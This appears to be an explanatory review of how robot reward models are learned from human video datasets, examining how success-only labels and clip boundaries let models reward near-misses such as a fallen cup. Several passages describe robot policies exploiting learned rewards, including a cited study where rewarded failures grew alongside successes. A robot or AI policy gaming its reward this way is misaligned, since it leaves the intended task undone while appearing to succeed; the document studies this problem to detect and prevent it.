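# Success-only demonstrations and clip boundaries as sources of reward shortcuts

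## How a robot reward is learned from videos of people

A robot reward model is a learned function that scores, from images or video, how well a robot is doing a stated task. Engineers use the score to train robots by trial and error, to select good recordings, and to decide when a robot should stop. They can train such a model on videos of people handling everyday objects, which are far more numerous than recordings of robots. The best-known collections, Ego4D, EPIC-KITCHENS and Something-Something, mostly pair short clips with descriptions of the action. Few of these descriptions mark an attempt as failed, and many training methods treat the last frame of a clip as a picture of the finished task. Both practices affect whether the model can tell a finished task from one that only looks finished.

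### Rewards and policies

In reinforcement learning, a robot attempts a task many times, and a training program shifts its behaviour toward whatever earned a higher score, called the reward. The robot chooses its actions by a rule called the policy, which takes in camera images and outputs movements of the arm and gripper. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) states that engineers have to specify the reward so that the policy that collects the most of it also does the job they had in mind. If some other behaviour earns more reward than doing the job, the training program shifts the policy toward that behaviour.

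A robot can receive a reward once, at the end of an attempt, or at every step. A reward given only at the end is simple, but a robot that never succeeds by luck has nothing to learn from. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for the growing interest in progress rewards, which score how far along the task is while the robot is still working.

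For a single task, an engineer can write the reward by hand. If the task is to put a cup on a shelf, the formula might penalise the distance between cup and shelf and add a bonus once the cup rests there with the gripper open. But the formula needs the cup's position, which a camera does not provide directly. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (Lin, Baweja and Held, 2019) lists ways laboratories have obtained such measurements, including fixing a motion sensor to a door handle, standing objects on scales, and attaching motion-capture markers to them. None of these methods works well for rope, cloth or food, and most of the work has to be repeated for the next task. Alternatively, a person can watch every attempt and mark it as good or bad, but this is slow.

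A learned reward model replaces the formula and the watcher with one function that takes a task description and some images and returns a judgment. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the outputs of these models have quite different meanings. Some models return the probability that the task is done, others a percentage of completion, and others a preference between two attempts. For the cup, the two judgments that matter most are whether it is on the shelf as intended and how close the robot has come to getting it there.

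### Why engineers turn to videos of people

A robot that works in many homes needs a reward that stays accurate when the shelf or cup is unfamiliar. Learning such a reward takes varied training data, which is expensive to collect on robots because someone has to supply the hardware, supervise the attempts and reset the scene after each one. In *Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos*, Chen, Nair and Finn (2021) argue that videos of people offer a way around this expense. These videos are plentiful, show many rooms and objects, and often come with activity labels in academic datasets.

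Videos of people do not contain robot actions. According to *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a camera worn by a person captures the hands, the objects and the order of events at close range. It does not capture motor commands, and images alone cannot fully determine the forces involved. A hand also differs from a gripper in shape and movement. A video of someone lifting a cup therefore does not show how hard a robot should squeeze it.

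This gap is a bigger problem for a policy than for a reward model. A policy has to produce the squeeze, while a reward model only has to judge the outcome, which is visible in many tasks. *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video* (McCarthy, Tan and colleagues, 2024) argues for learning rewards from video because a reward function can often run on visual information alone, whereas a policy may need to sense force.

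The same survey also lists reward labels, goal labels and end-of-episode markers as missing from raw video, and these do matter for a reward. Without them, there is no record of whether the attempt went well, what the person was trying to do, or when they had done it. A written label supplies the goal, and start and end times supply a form of end marker. In place of reward labels, training methods commonly assume that the person did what the written label names and had done it by the time the clip stops.

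### A cup on a shelf

Suppose a video shows a person picking up a cup from a counter and putting it on a shelf. An annotator marks the start and end of those few seconds, which are the clip's boundaries, and labels the clip "put cup on shelf". In some collections, a fixed rule or the person filming sets the boundaries instead. In the last frame, the cup stands upright on the shelf and the hand is out of view. A training method that treats this last frame as showing the finished task uses it as the goal frame.

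*Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) introduced VIP, a well-known method of this family trained on Ego4D. VIP's neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, so that the distance between any two images can be measured. Training encourages the frames of a video to move steadily closer to the goal frame as the video plays. The method also cuts shorter stretches out of each video and treats the last frame of each stretch as a goal, so its goal frames need not fall on an annotator's boundary. An engineer then gives the robot a picture of the finished task, and the robot earns reward at each step for bringing its camera image closer to that picture.

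In the simplest version of the cup example, the last frame of the person's video is the goal picture. The robot's camera images start far from it, with the cup on the counter. If the network works as intended, they get closer as the gripper lifts the cup, and are closest when the cup is on the shelf and the arm has drawn back. An engineer could instead use a photo of a cup on the robot's own shelf, which would remove differences in lighting and furniture without changing how the comparison works.

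Other methods use the clip without a goal frame. Chen and colleagues train a network to judge whether two videos show the same task, and score the robot by comparing its video with a person's. McCarthy and colleagues review another group of methods, which measure how well the robot's video fits the sentence "put cup on shelf". In each case, the person's clip serves as an example of the task done correctly.

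### When the cup falls over

When the robot tries the task, it grips the cup, lifts it and sets it down on the shelf, but the cup's base catches the shelf's edge as the gripper opens. The hand withdraws, and the cup lies on its side.

A literal reader might object that the cup is on the shelf, so the robot has done what the label asked. The person who wanted the cup put away meant it to stand, though, and the clip shows it standing. Zhang and colleagues note that language often leaves out physical details of this kind, which is one reason for giving a robot a picture of the goal. Take standing upright, then, as part of the task. The attempt is a near-miss: it looks much like a success and leaves the task undone. (The term has a second use in this literature. Lee and colleagues apply "near-miss" to successful videos that they have cut short or paired with a slightly wrong instruction, so that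 no robot actually missed anything.)

The final camera image looks much like the goal frame. The cup is on the shelf, the counter is clear, the hand has gone and nothing is moving, but the cup has fallen over. Whether the score drops depends on how much weight the network gives to that difference, and nothing in the clip required it to give any. If a reward model with a yes-or-no output scores this attempt as a success, the result is a false positive. With a graded score, a false positive depends on where the threshold is set, and the nearest equivalent is a fallen cup that scores about as high as a standing one.

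False positives do more damage than false negatives. Lin and colleagues explain that a robot rewarded for a wrong state will keep trying to reach it, while a robot that sometimes goes unrewarded for a real success can still learn the task, perhaps slowly, as long as other successes earn reward. Rewarding fallen cups, for example, trains the robot to knock them over, whereas missing some standing cups may only slow its learning.

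Even if a reward scores a standing cup higher than a fallen one, training may make both outcomes more common. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained robots against learned visual rewards and found that successes and one persuasive kind of failure, opening the wrong drawer, increased together. They attribute this to training making an outcome more frequent when it outscores the attempts it competes with. Early on, a robot learning the cup task mostly leaves the cup on the counter, and those attempts score well below a fallen cup on the shelf. By that reasoning, training could replace failed lifts with both standing and fallen cups, and an engineer who watched only the success rate would see it rise and could miss the increase in fallen cups.

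If a model overlooks the cup's orientation, the most likely cause is a shortcut, meaning a cue that goes with success in the training data but is not what makes the task done. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons are in the other two, so the network could sort them perfectly by either shape or position. It learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved. Testing it on more pictures with the old layout would not have revealed the problem, because both rules give the same answers there.

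In the cup clips, the withdrawn hand could serve the same role as position. People let go of a cup once it is standing, so a frame with a cup on the shelf and no hand nearly always shows a finished task. A model that rewarded "cup on shelf, hand gone" would fit such clips about as well as one that rewarded an upright cup. *Video-Language Critic* (2024) raises the concern that a reward model may respond to an even cruder cue, the mere presence of the right objects, and suggests adding failures filmed in similar scenes as a remedy.

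### Missing failures and misleading endings

Two claims about this example are easy to confuse. The first is that the training labels contain no failures, so nothing in training penalises a high score for a fallen cup. The second is that the clips end at a point that provides a misleading cue, such as the absent hand, and that the model has learned to rely on it.

The first claim concerns success-only data, which is training data in which no attempt is labelled as failed. The footage may still contain failures. For example, if someone in a kitchen video knocks a cup over, an annotator who is recording actions rather than results may still write "put cup on shelf". That clip then teaches the model that a fallen cup is what the task looks like, which is worse than having no failures in the data.

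Negative examples do not necessarily solve this problem either. The negatives that Chen and colleagues use are videos of other tasks. For the cup, a negative might show someone taking a cup off the shelf, and a model can learn to reject that without learning anything about fallen cups. *Adapt2Reward* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with a drawer. A model trained on human video may distinguish "closing a drawer" from "opening a drawer" but fail to detect that a drawer was left partly open. The paper presents this as motivation for its method, so the claim still needs to be tested. *ReWiND* (2025) raises the same concern about robot training sets made up of successful demonstrations, where the model may give high scores to kinds of failure that were not in its training data.

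Evidence for the first claim is fairly direct. A video collection's documentation shows whether annotators recorded outcomes, and a method's training procedure shows what it used as negatives. Determining whether the finished model fails on fallen cups requires testing it on failed attempts, because many reward models start from networks already trained on large amounts of other material and may have learned there how cups ought to stand. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a distinction the labels do not teach can still transfer from earlier training or other data.

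Suppose the annotator had ended the clip when the cup touched the shelf. The goal frame would then show a hand wrapped around the cup, and a robot that pressed the cup against the shelf and never let go would match it well. Both versions of the clip have the same label and neither contains a failure, so moving the boundary alone changes which kind of near-miss is likely to receive a high reward.

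A high score for a fallen cup is therefore weak evidence about the effect of where training clips end. The model may be responding to the hand's absence, it may be ignoring small objects, or the camera angle may make a fallen cup hard to see. Separating these explanations requires comparisons that change one thing at a time. A tester could show the model a standing cup with the hand still in view and a fallen cup with the hand gone, or train two models on the same clips cut at different moments. Liang and colleagues use a similar principle in their robot tests, pairing an attempt that deserves credit with one that shares its usual cues but does not deserve credit. Their pairs cover motion, wrong objects, undone work and hidden views, but not how the training clips are cut.

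Elapsed time is closely related to the ending cue. Many methods assume that later frames of a successful video are nearer to completion, and a model can satisfy that assumption by tracking elapsed time. Zhang and colleagues observe that testing only on smooth, successful demonstrations cannot distinguish such a model from one that follows the task. The robot with the fallen cup has taken about as long as a successful one and made the same motions in the same order.

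Adding labelled failures is the obvious experiment. It tests the first claim most directly, but it can mislead about the second. If the new failure clips all end while the cup is still rolling, and the success clips all end after everything has stopped moving, a model can tell them apart by motion alone. It would then score well on held-out clips cut the same way, but still count a cup lying motionless on its side as a success.

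## What the video collections recorded and where their clips end

Researchers who train rewards on videos of people usually treat the clips as examples of success. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, describe VIP and the method of Chen and colleagues as relying on "task-annotated human videos of successful behaviours". That fairly describes how those methods use the clips. But the makers of EPIC-KITCHENS, Ego4D and Something-Something wanted videos for training networks to recognise actions, find them in long videos or predict the next one, not examples of success. For these tasks, annotators need to know what a person was doing, but not whether it worked.

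The footage in EPIC-KITCHENS and Ego4D very probably includes failed attempts that the labels do not mark. Something-Something includes failures that people were asked to act out, and those clips have their own labels. The collections also differ in who decided where a clip stops, which affects what its last frame is likely to show.

### EPIC-KITCHENS

EPIC-KITCHENS is a collection of kitchen videos from head-mounted cameras. For *Scaling Egocentric Vision*, Damen, Doughty and colleagues (2018) recruited 32 volunteers in four cities to film every visit to their own kitchens for three consecutive days. The volunteers followed no script and recorded 55 hours of video. Damen and colleagues expected the footage to show things that scripted videos lack, including people searching for an item, changing their minds and meeting "unexpected surprises". They give no count of failed attempts, but 55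 hours of ordinary cooking very likely include some spills or dropped spoons.

Each volunteer then described the actions aloud while watching the recordings. The instructions specified a present-tense verb and an object, as in "wash carrot", and suggested narrating a long action again, as in "still stirring soup". Volunteers did not have to say whether an action had worked. The resulting phrases average 2.8 words, which leaves little room to describe an outcome.

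Damen and colleagues had the volunteers narrate their own videos because the person who performed an action is best placed to say what it was. As a result, the labels tend to describe what people meant to do. Under the instructions, someone who knocked a cup over while putting it away could narrate "put cup on shelf" or "drop cup", or could skip the mishap and narrate only "pick up cup".

One of the published transcripts may contain an unmarked failure. A volunteer emptying a bin narrates "tie the bag" and, about three and a half seconds later, "tie the bag again". The first knot may have come undone, or the volunteer may have wanted two knots. Either way, a training program that reads the transcript gets two examples of tying a bag, and if the first knot failed, one of them is a failed attempt that isn't labeled as one.

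The volunteers tended to describe an action after it had happened, so Damen and colleagues hired crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to mark when each narrated action started and ended. A segment had to last at least half a second and could not start before the previous action had started, though segments could overlap. Workers could also report that an action did not appear in the video. This removed only 32 of the 39,596 narrations, so it cannot have removed many failures.

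Four workers marked the start and end of each action, and Damen and colleagues combined their segments using intersection over union, which is the time two segments share divided by the total time they cover together. Scores range from 0 for segments that don't overlap to 1 for identical segments. The researchers chose the segment that agreed best, on average, with everyone's, then found the other segment that scored highest against it. If the two scored above 0.5, the final segment ran from the earlier start to the later end. Otherwise, the researchers kept the chosen segment.

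This rule can affect what a goal frame shows. Suppose the best worker timed "put cup on shelf" from 10 to 13 seconds, stopping when the cup touched the shelf, and the closest colleague timed it from 10.5 to 14 seconds, stopping when the hand had drawn back. The two segments share 2.5 seconds and together cover 4, so the score is 0.625. The clip therefore runs to 14 seconds, and its last frame shows a cup on a shelf with no hand. If the colleague had waited until 17 seconds, the score would have been about 0.36, and the clip would have ended at 13 seconds with a hand still around the cup.

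Damen and colleagues introduced the merge because the best single segment was sometimes too tight. A merge can move the end later but never earlier, so it tends to favour an ending in which the hand has withdrawn. The last frame of an EPIC-KITCHENS clip usually shows the scene at, or shortly after, the moment when an outside annotator judged the action to be over. How much of a result it shows depends on the verb. After "open fridge" the door should be open, whereas "still stirring soup" has no finished state. The volunteers narrated a new action every 4.9 seconds on average, so by the last frame the person may already be reaching for something else.

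A 2020 extension, EPIC-KITCHENS-100, brought the collection to 100 hours and 89,977 action segments. Participants could now pause the video while they spoke, which let them describe short actions they would have missed before. In two equally long stretches narrated by the same participant, the number of actions rose from 20 with the old method to 56 with the new one. The older narration left out actions such as picking up a bag that someone had dropped on the floor, which is about the closest example of a fumble in the documentation. Five workers now timed each action instead of four, but the rule for combining their answers stayed the same, and the annotation still had no field for the outcome.

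The extension also sorts its verbs into broader groups, one of which, "leave", includes "put", "throw" and "drop". Under these broader labels, setting a cup down and dropping it count as the same action. Robot researchers may use narrower labels and still keep almost all the segments. *Pre-training Auto-regressive Robotic Models with 4D Representations* (2025), for instance, used 75,041 of 75,886 segments as training episodes, each with a verb and a noun as its instruction, and removed only those that ran too long.

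*HD-EPIC* (2025), a newer collection in the same family, has much fuller descriptions. It asked participants to narrate what they did and, where relevant, how and why. Of its sentences, 81% are unique, compared with 15% in EPIC-KITCHENS and 22% in Ego4D. The filming followed the earlier pattern of three days of unscripted kitchen activity, and each action has a start and end time. The reason given for an action helps in judging success because it can include the goal, which a phrase like "pick up cup" leaves out. Someone would still have to compare the goal with the video, since the narrators did not have to report whether they had achieved it.

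### Disagreement over where an action ends

Some of the EPIC-KITCHENS researchers had already studied how people choose start and end times. In *Trespassing the Boundaries*, Moltisanti, Wray and colleagues (2017) examined three smaller collections of first-person video: BEOID, GTEA Gaze+ and CMU. They found that many segments run from the first frame in which the hands are visible to the last, while others contain only the physical interaction with the object.

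The convention based on visible hands could give a reward model a misleading cue. In the cup example, it ends the clip just as the hand leaves the view, so every such clip would end with a hand at the edge of the frame, whatever the cup was doing. That cue would come from the annotation rather than the task of putting cups on shelves. Moltisanti and colleagues did not study reward models, so they did not test whether one would learn it.

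Segments also varied within a single collection. One GTEA Gaze+ segment of "cut pepper" lasts 3 seconds and covers a single slice. Another lasts 80 seconds and runs from the person picking up the knife until the whole pepper is sliced. If a training method treated the last frame of each segment as an image of a cut pepper, the image from the shorter segment would show a nearly whole pepper.

To measure how boundaries affect recognition, Moltisanti and colleagues trained a neural network to name the action in a segment, using the original start and end times. They then tested it on held-out segments, both as annotated and with the start and end moved by up to two seconds each. They kept only the altered versions whose intersection over union with the original was at least 0.5. The table gives the network's accuracy and an example of how annotators in each collection cut a segment of someone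 pouring oil or sugar.

| Collection | How annotators cut a pouring action | Accuracy, original times | Accuracy, altered times |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEOID | Closely around the pouring | 93.5% | 83.8% |
| CMU | Includes picking up the container and putting it down | 76.0% | 71.7% |
| GTEA Gaze+ | Starts late, with some oil already in the pan | 61.2% | 59.6% |

An older recognition method using hand-designed motion features lost about ten percentage points on BEOID as well. In CMU, accuracy fell by more than 20% for both methods as the overlap with the original segment dropped from above 0.9 to just above 0.5. Moltisanti and colleagues warn against taking the small drop for GTEA Gaze+ as a good sign, because they had found its boundaries to be the least consistent of the three collections, so moving them did not change the segments in any systematic way.

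These figures concern naming an action, which is easier than judging whether it succeeded. The network also averaged its answers over up to 20 frames from random points in the segment, which should have reduced the effect of moving a boundary. A reward method that uses only the last frame as its goal does no such averaging, so it may well be more sensitive to where the clip ends, though this is an inference.

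Moltisanti and colleagues also asked five people to mark when the same actions started and ended in a BEOID video. The intersection over union between pairs of annotators averaged 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so many pairs must have fallen below the 0.5 threshold that EPIC-KITCHENS later used for merging. EPIC-KITCHENS compares only the best-matched segments, which should meet the threshold more often, but ordinary disagreement of this size could still affect whether a clip ends with a hand in view.

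As a remedy, the researchers proposed Rubicon Boundaries. The name comes from a psychological model of action, which refers to Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon, after which he could not turn back. The annotator starts the segment with the last preparatory movement, such as bringing the knife to the pepper, and ends it when the person achieves the goal. With these instructions, average agreement rose from 0.63 to 0.83. Three people relabelled GTEA Gaze+ in the same way, and the network's accuracy on that collection rose from 61.2% to 65.6%.

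University students applied the scheme without help, but only a quarter of the Mechanical Turk workers answered the control questions about it correctly. Damen and colleagues later trained their own Mechanical Turk workers with a clip from their earlier work on temporal bounds, so some of the ideas behind the scheme probably carried over into EPIC-KITCHENS.

For successful attempts, Rubicon Boundaries would put the last frame about where a goal-frame method needs it. Failed attempts do not fit the definition, because if the cup falls over, the person never achieves the goal and the annotator has to choose some other moment to stop. An annotator who stops when the cup comes to rest and labels the clip "put cup on shelf" produces a false goal frame, despite following the scheme as closely as possible.

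### Ego4D

*Ego4D* (Grauman, Westbury and colleagues, 2021) is far larger than EPIC-KITCHENS and covers much more than cooking. It contains 3,670 hours of video from 931 people in nine countries, who wore a camera for one to ten hours at a time. Most of the footage is unscripted, but in some places the researchers chose the activity. In Tokyo, for example, 41 people did woodworking, origami and other crafts in a laboratory, though they were still making real objects and could presumably make mistakes.

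Paid annotators narrated the videos, not the people who wore the cameras. They watched five minutes of footage, then watched it again, pausing to mark the moment and write a sentence whenever something happened. Grauman and colleagues told them to imagine describing the video over the phone to a friend who could not see it. An outsider following these instructions seems less likely than an EPIC-KITCHENS volunteer to report what the camera wearer intended instead of what happened.

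The narrations probably do include some mishaps. In one published example, the camera wearer "drops the plate". It is unclear from this sentence whether the plate slipped or the person dropped it on purpose, and Grauman and colleagues caution that the annotators' local word choices affect the narrations. A search for "drops" would find candidate failures, but someone would have to watch the video to check them. Even a real accident would be described as a completed act of dropping, with no link to what the person was trying to do with the plate.

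Each of these sentences has a single time stamp and no end time. Two annotators narrated every video independently, and Grauman and colleagues kept the two versions separate. A smaller set of labels, covering 110 longer activities such as setting the table, includes start and end times. For everything else, anyone who wants a clip has to choose a rule for cutting it from the longer video.

For the part of Ego4D concerned with hands and objects, Grauman and colleagues chose such a rule themselves. They cut eight seconds of video centred on the time stamp of a narration, and the resulting set contains 88,585 clips. Annotators then looked for a change in the state of an object and marked three frames in each clip:

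- The point of no return is the frame in which the change begins. Annotators marked this one first, because it is the least ambiguous.
- The PRE frame comes from some moment before the change.
- The POST frame comes from some moment after the change is complete.

For a person sawing a piece of wood, the point of no return would be around when the saw first cuts into the wood, and the POST frame would show two pieces. The idea of a point of no return comes from the same psychological model as Rubicon Boundaries. Reaching this point does not guarantee success, though the name may suggest it, because the saw could still jam halfway through. Du and colleagues nevertheless used it as the moment of success when they trained a success detector on Ego4D.

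The POST frame is better suited to showing the finished task. Annotators could pick any frame after the change that showed the relevant objects in full, so it may come immediately afterwards or some seconds later. The published procedure does not cover changes that start but never finish. An annotator who saw a plank left half-sawn would presumably have had to skip the clip or pick the best frame available.

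No annotator chose the last frame of the eight-second clip, which is distinct from the POST frame. The point of no return usually falls near the middle of the clip, and always guessing the middle frame would give an average error of only about one second. The clip therefore tends to stop about four seconds after the change begins. Most POST frames come soon after the point of no return, so in a typical clip the change is over before the end and the person may have moved on to something else. In long, repetitive actions such as knitting, the change is still under way when the clip stops. By contrast, annotators wrote 63.6 sentences a minute for a video of someone harvesting crops, so eight seconds of it would include several actions.

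The last frame of an Ego4D clip depends mainly on the rule used to cut it. Under the eight-second rule, it often shows the aftermath of the named action and sometimes the middle of the next one. A clip cut closer to the time stamp tends to end just as the action starts to take effect. VIP also cuts its own segments from the videos, and that choice further affects where the footage ends.

To test whether a network can detect a change of state, Grauman and colleagues assembled 47,230 Ego4D clips with a change and 50,634 without one. The clips without a change are the closest the collection comes to a count of failures, but they are a poor count because the labels do not separate a person who strains at a jar lid without opening it from a person who is simply holding the jar. A failure can also be labeled as a positive example, as when someone saws a board in the wrong place and so changes its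 state.

Even this simpler distinction was difficult for the networks that Grauman and colleagues tried in 2021. The best network classified 67.6% of the test clips correctly, while answering "change" every time would have scored 47.7%. The researchers attributed part of the difficulty to the wide variety of objects and changes in the videos.

### Something-Something

The labels in Something-Something came before the videos. Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017), in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, wrote templates such as "Dropping [something] into [something]" and paid crowdworkers to film themselves acting them out. Workers picked a template, chose objects, uploaded a video and filled in the blanks with the objects' names. The first version contains 108,499 clips, each two to six seconds long, across 174 templates. Mahdisoltani,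 Fleet and colleagues (2018), in *On the effectiveness of task granularity for transfer learning*, describe a second version with 220,847 clips of the same 174 actions.

This order of work made it possible to check a clip against its label. Software tested each submission for properties such as length and uniqueness, and a human operator then verified that it was correct. If a worker chose "Putting [something] upright on the table" and the object toppled, the operator should have rejected the clip. The operator's check is the closest thing to a success label in any of the three collections. Rejected clips would have been an easy source of failed attempts, but Goyal and colleagues do not report how many there were.

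The dataset's designers were also concerned that a network could "cheat" by working out the action from the position of the hands, the overall speed of movement or the shaking of the camera. To prevent this, they grouped templates that look alike and, in some groups, included a pretended version of the action. A worker who pretends to put something behind a box makes the movement but does not leave the object there. Since the hands do much the same in both versions, a network has to attend to where the object is. This is close to the problem of the withdrawn hand in the cup example, and the designers had seen it several years before VIP.

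At least 25 of the 174 labels describe an action that people faked or failed to complete. Of these, 21 begin with "Pretending", and some also cover real failures, such as "Pretending or trying and failing to twist [something]". The other four begin with "Trying" or "Failing", such as "Trying to pour [something] into [something], but missing so it spills next to it".

Goyal and colleagues give no total for the clips under these labels, but we can make a rough estimate from their other figures. Every template in the first version has at least 77 clips, so the 25 labels have at least 1,925. If each had the average of about 620, they would have 15,500, or 14% of the collection. The chipmaker Qualcomm, which now distributes the second version, publishes a clip count for each label. The average across all 174 labels is about 1,270. Pretending to scoop something up has 389 clips, while the ordinary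 template "Putting something on a surface" has 4,081.

Some labels outside the 25 also describe things going wrong. Qualcomm lists 442 clips in which people put an object onto something that cannot support it, so it falls. In another template, which closely resembles the fallen cup case, the worker takes an object that cannot stand, sets it upright on the table, and lets it fall on its side. Something-Something therefore contains labelled failures, and researchers can find examples of toppled objects there.

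The way people staged these examples creates a weakness. To film an object that falls when someone stands it up, a worker had to choose an object that cannot stand. The falling clips probably show pens and spoons, while the successful ones show cups and bottles. A network could therefore separate the two groups by the kind of object, without using its final orientation. Goyal and colleagues encouraged workers to film all the actions in a group with the same object, which would remove this cue, but the wording of these two templates makes that impossible. The collection may contain few examples of a cup that could have stood but didn't.

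A network also learns a narrower distinction from pretended actions. The object is missing from the surface after a pretended placement, so the network can tell it from a real one by checking whether the object is there. That check would help a reward model reject a robot that pretends to place a cup and then carries it away. It would do little to help the model reject a robot that leaves the cup lying on its side on the shelf.

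In this collection, a clip of a missed pour is a correct example of its own template, and an operator approved it as such. It counts as a failure only when someone compares it with the template for pouring one thing into another. Shortening the labels for training can remove this distinction. In one experiment, Goyal and colleagues reduced a selection of templates to ten simple classes and put the missed pours in "Pouring [something]" together with the successful ones. They had good reason to simplify, since the networks of the time had trouble telling similar-looking templates apart. On all 174 labels, their network was right only 11.5% of the time.

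Labeling these clips is difficult partly because one frame often does not show which action a person is performing. Mahdisoltani and colleagues tested this on the second version of the collection, using networks first trained on still photographs. With only the middle frame of each clip, the networks' labels were correct about 13% of the time. Averaging the outputs over 48 frames raised this to at most 17.6%. Adding a component that processes the frames in order raised the accuracy of the better of two networks to 31.7%, so the sequence of events carried information that the separate frames did not.

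Mahdisoltani and colleagues did not try the last frame, which for many templates should be more informative than the middle one. The person filming decided when to stop, and Goyal and colleagues describe no rule for what the final frame had to show. When the template involves putting, opening or folding something, the result is probably in view at the end. The operator's check also makes it more likely than in EPIC-KITCHENS or Ego4D that the person did what the label describes. Clips of "Holding [something]" have no result to show. A clip of a missed pour is likely to end with a puddle beside a glass, and that frame shows the finished task only if the training method keeps the whole label, including the miss.

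## How training methods turn the end of a clip into the goal

A collection's labels and clip boundaries affect a reward model only through the training objective, the formula that training minimizes. Most objectives that researchers have used on human video compare examples, raising the model's score for some, called positives, and lowering it for others, called negatives. In the cup example, how the model scores a fallen cup depends largely on whether anything like one appears among the negatives.

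The first of these methods compared whole videos. Later ones measured how far a scene is from the last frame of a clip, and by 2026 some researchers had begun to question that measure.

### Comparing whole videos by task

Domain-agnostic Video Discriminator (DVD), a method Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, predicts whether two videos show the same task. A network called an encoder turns each video into a list of numbers, and a smaller network compares the two lists.

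Each training example consists of three videos: a video $a$, a second video $a'$ with the same task label, and a video $b$ with a different label. If $R$ is the estimated probability that two videos match, the loss is

$$-\log R(a,a')-\log\bigl(1-R(a,b)\bigr)$$

The first term is small when the model gives the matching pair a probability near 1, and the second is small when it gives the mismatched pair a probability near 0. About half of the videos come from robots, so the model has to recognise a task whether a hand or a gripper performs it.

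A near-miss could serve as video $b$ only if it had its own label. Something-Something has such labels, but Chen and colleagues used at most 15 of its 174 tasks, and none of those 15 is a pretended or failed action. They chose tasks that suit a single robot arm, such as closing something or pushing it from left to right. Two of the tasks come close to describing a failure: poking an object so lightly that it doesn't move, and pushing an object so that it moves only slightly. As negatives for an ordinary push, these clips could teach the model that touching an object is not enough, but they would not teach it to check whether a cup is still upright.

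Chen and colleagues used an encoder already trained on all of Something-Something's second version, not just these 15 tasks, and left it unchanged. Its training data therefore probably included the pretended and failed actions, so its output may carry some information about whether an action worked. But the comparison network learned from the 15 tasks and a few robot tasks, which gave it little opportunity to learn to use that information.

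DVD also depends less on clip boundaries than later methods do. It trains on a random stretch of 20 to 40 consecutive frames from each clip, so some of its positive examples are unfinished actions. For example, a stretch from a longer clip of someone closing a drawer can stop while the drawer is still open and still count as a positive example of closing.

To control a robot with DVD, a program proposes 100 movement sequences, and another network predicts the video each would produce. DVD compares these videos with one human demonstration, and the robot carries out one of the five best matches. Chen and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks: closing a drawer, turning a faucet and pushing a cup towards a coffee machine. In scenes with new colours, camera angles and layouts, adding human videos to the robot recordings raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points on average.

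In a harder test, the training data left out the three tasks. Success averaged 33% with robot recordings alone and 55% with human videos of nine tasks added, compared with 20% for random movements. On a real arm, the robot closed a toy kitchen door in 5 of 20 attempts without human videos and in 13 of 20 with human videos of six tasks. Its successes at pushing a tissue box in a direction that was not in the training data rose from 6 to 14. Human videos of 12 tasks gave worse results on the real arm than videos of six. Chen and colleagues put the overall gain at 15 to 20 points.

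This is good evidence that successful human videos help a model recognise a task in an unfamiliar place. It is much weaker evidence about near-misses, partly because the simulated drawer test counted a partly closed drawer as closed. The drawer started at an opening of 0.07 in the simulator's units and passed below 0.05, so it could pass with about 70% of its opening left. The real kitchen door had to close completely. Chen and colleagues also published an example in which DVD ranked a predicted video of that door closing above one of it staying open, but this compares a finished task with an untouched one. They describe all their tasks as coarse.

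### Matching a sentence to later frames

A year later, *R3M* (Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2022) trained an image network on Ego4D. One part of its objective places frames that are close in time near each other and pushes apart frames from different clips. Another part uses a scoring network that receives the clip's opening frame, a later frame and a sentence describing the clip, and estimates how well the change between the two frames completes the described action.

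Let $G$ be this score, $o_0$ the opening frame, $o_i$ an earlier frame, $o_j$ a later one and $l$ the sentence. The loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{G(o_0,o_j,l)}}{e^{G(o_0,o_j,l)}+e^{G(o_0,o_i,l)}+e^{G(\text{other clip},\,l)}}$$

The loss is small when the later frame scores well above both the earlier frame and the frames from another clip. For "put cup on shelf", the positive might show the cup on the shelf, and the negatives might show the same cup still on the counter and someone knitting in another clip.

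An attempt at a task can fail by stopping short, as when a cup is held just below the shelf, or by ending wrongly, as when the cup is lying on its side. R3M's negatives include many unfinished attempts, because every clip passes through unfinished states. They include wrong endings only by chance, and an accident that the description does not mention counts as a positive.

R3M's training samples the final frame from anywhere in the last 20% of the clip. In a five-second clip, that is the last second, so for the same kind of action, the hand may be on the cup in some final frames and gone in others. This probably makes R3M less sensitive to exactly where the clip ends than a method that always uses the last frame.

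Nair and colleagues tested R3M for processing a robot's camera images and left its use as a reward to future work. Their robots learned by copying demonstrations. Across 12 simulated tasks, policies that used R3M succeeded 62% of the time, more than 10 points above those that used earlier image networks. The success rate was 53% when R3M was trained without the language part of its objective. A real robot arm in a student's apartment learned five tasks, including folding a towel and putting lettuce in a pan, from 20 demonstrations each. It succeeded in 56% of attempts with R3M and 24% with CLIP, a widely used network trained to match images with captions.

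These results show that Ego4D contains useful information about objects and actions, but not that R3M can score an attempt. R3M's scores worked poorly when other researchers used them as a reward.

### Counting frames to the goal

VIP, which appeared later in 2022, used the same Ego4D clips as R3M (about 72,000, each 10 to 150 frames long) but ignored the descriptions. Ma and colleagues treated each clip as if the person lost one point for every frame before reaching a goal. The value of a frame is then roughly the negative of the number of frames left, with distant frames counting for less. VIP represents this value as a negative distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers the network uses to represent images.

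Suppose a clip of the cup has 60 frames. In one training step, VIP might use the stretch from frame 12 to frame 40 and two neighbouring frames inside it, 25 and 26. Frame 40 is the goal for that step, even if it shows the cup in mid-air. VIP therefore learns how far apart two moments in a video are, whether or not the later one shows a finished task.

Let $d(o)$ be the distance from frame $o$ to the goal frame, $o_{\text{first}}$ the first frame of the stretch, and $o_k$ and $o_{k+1}$ the two neighbours. The loss is

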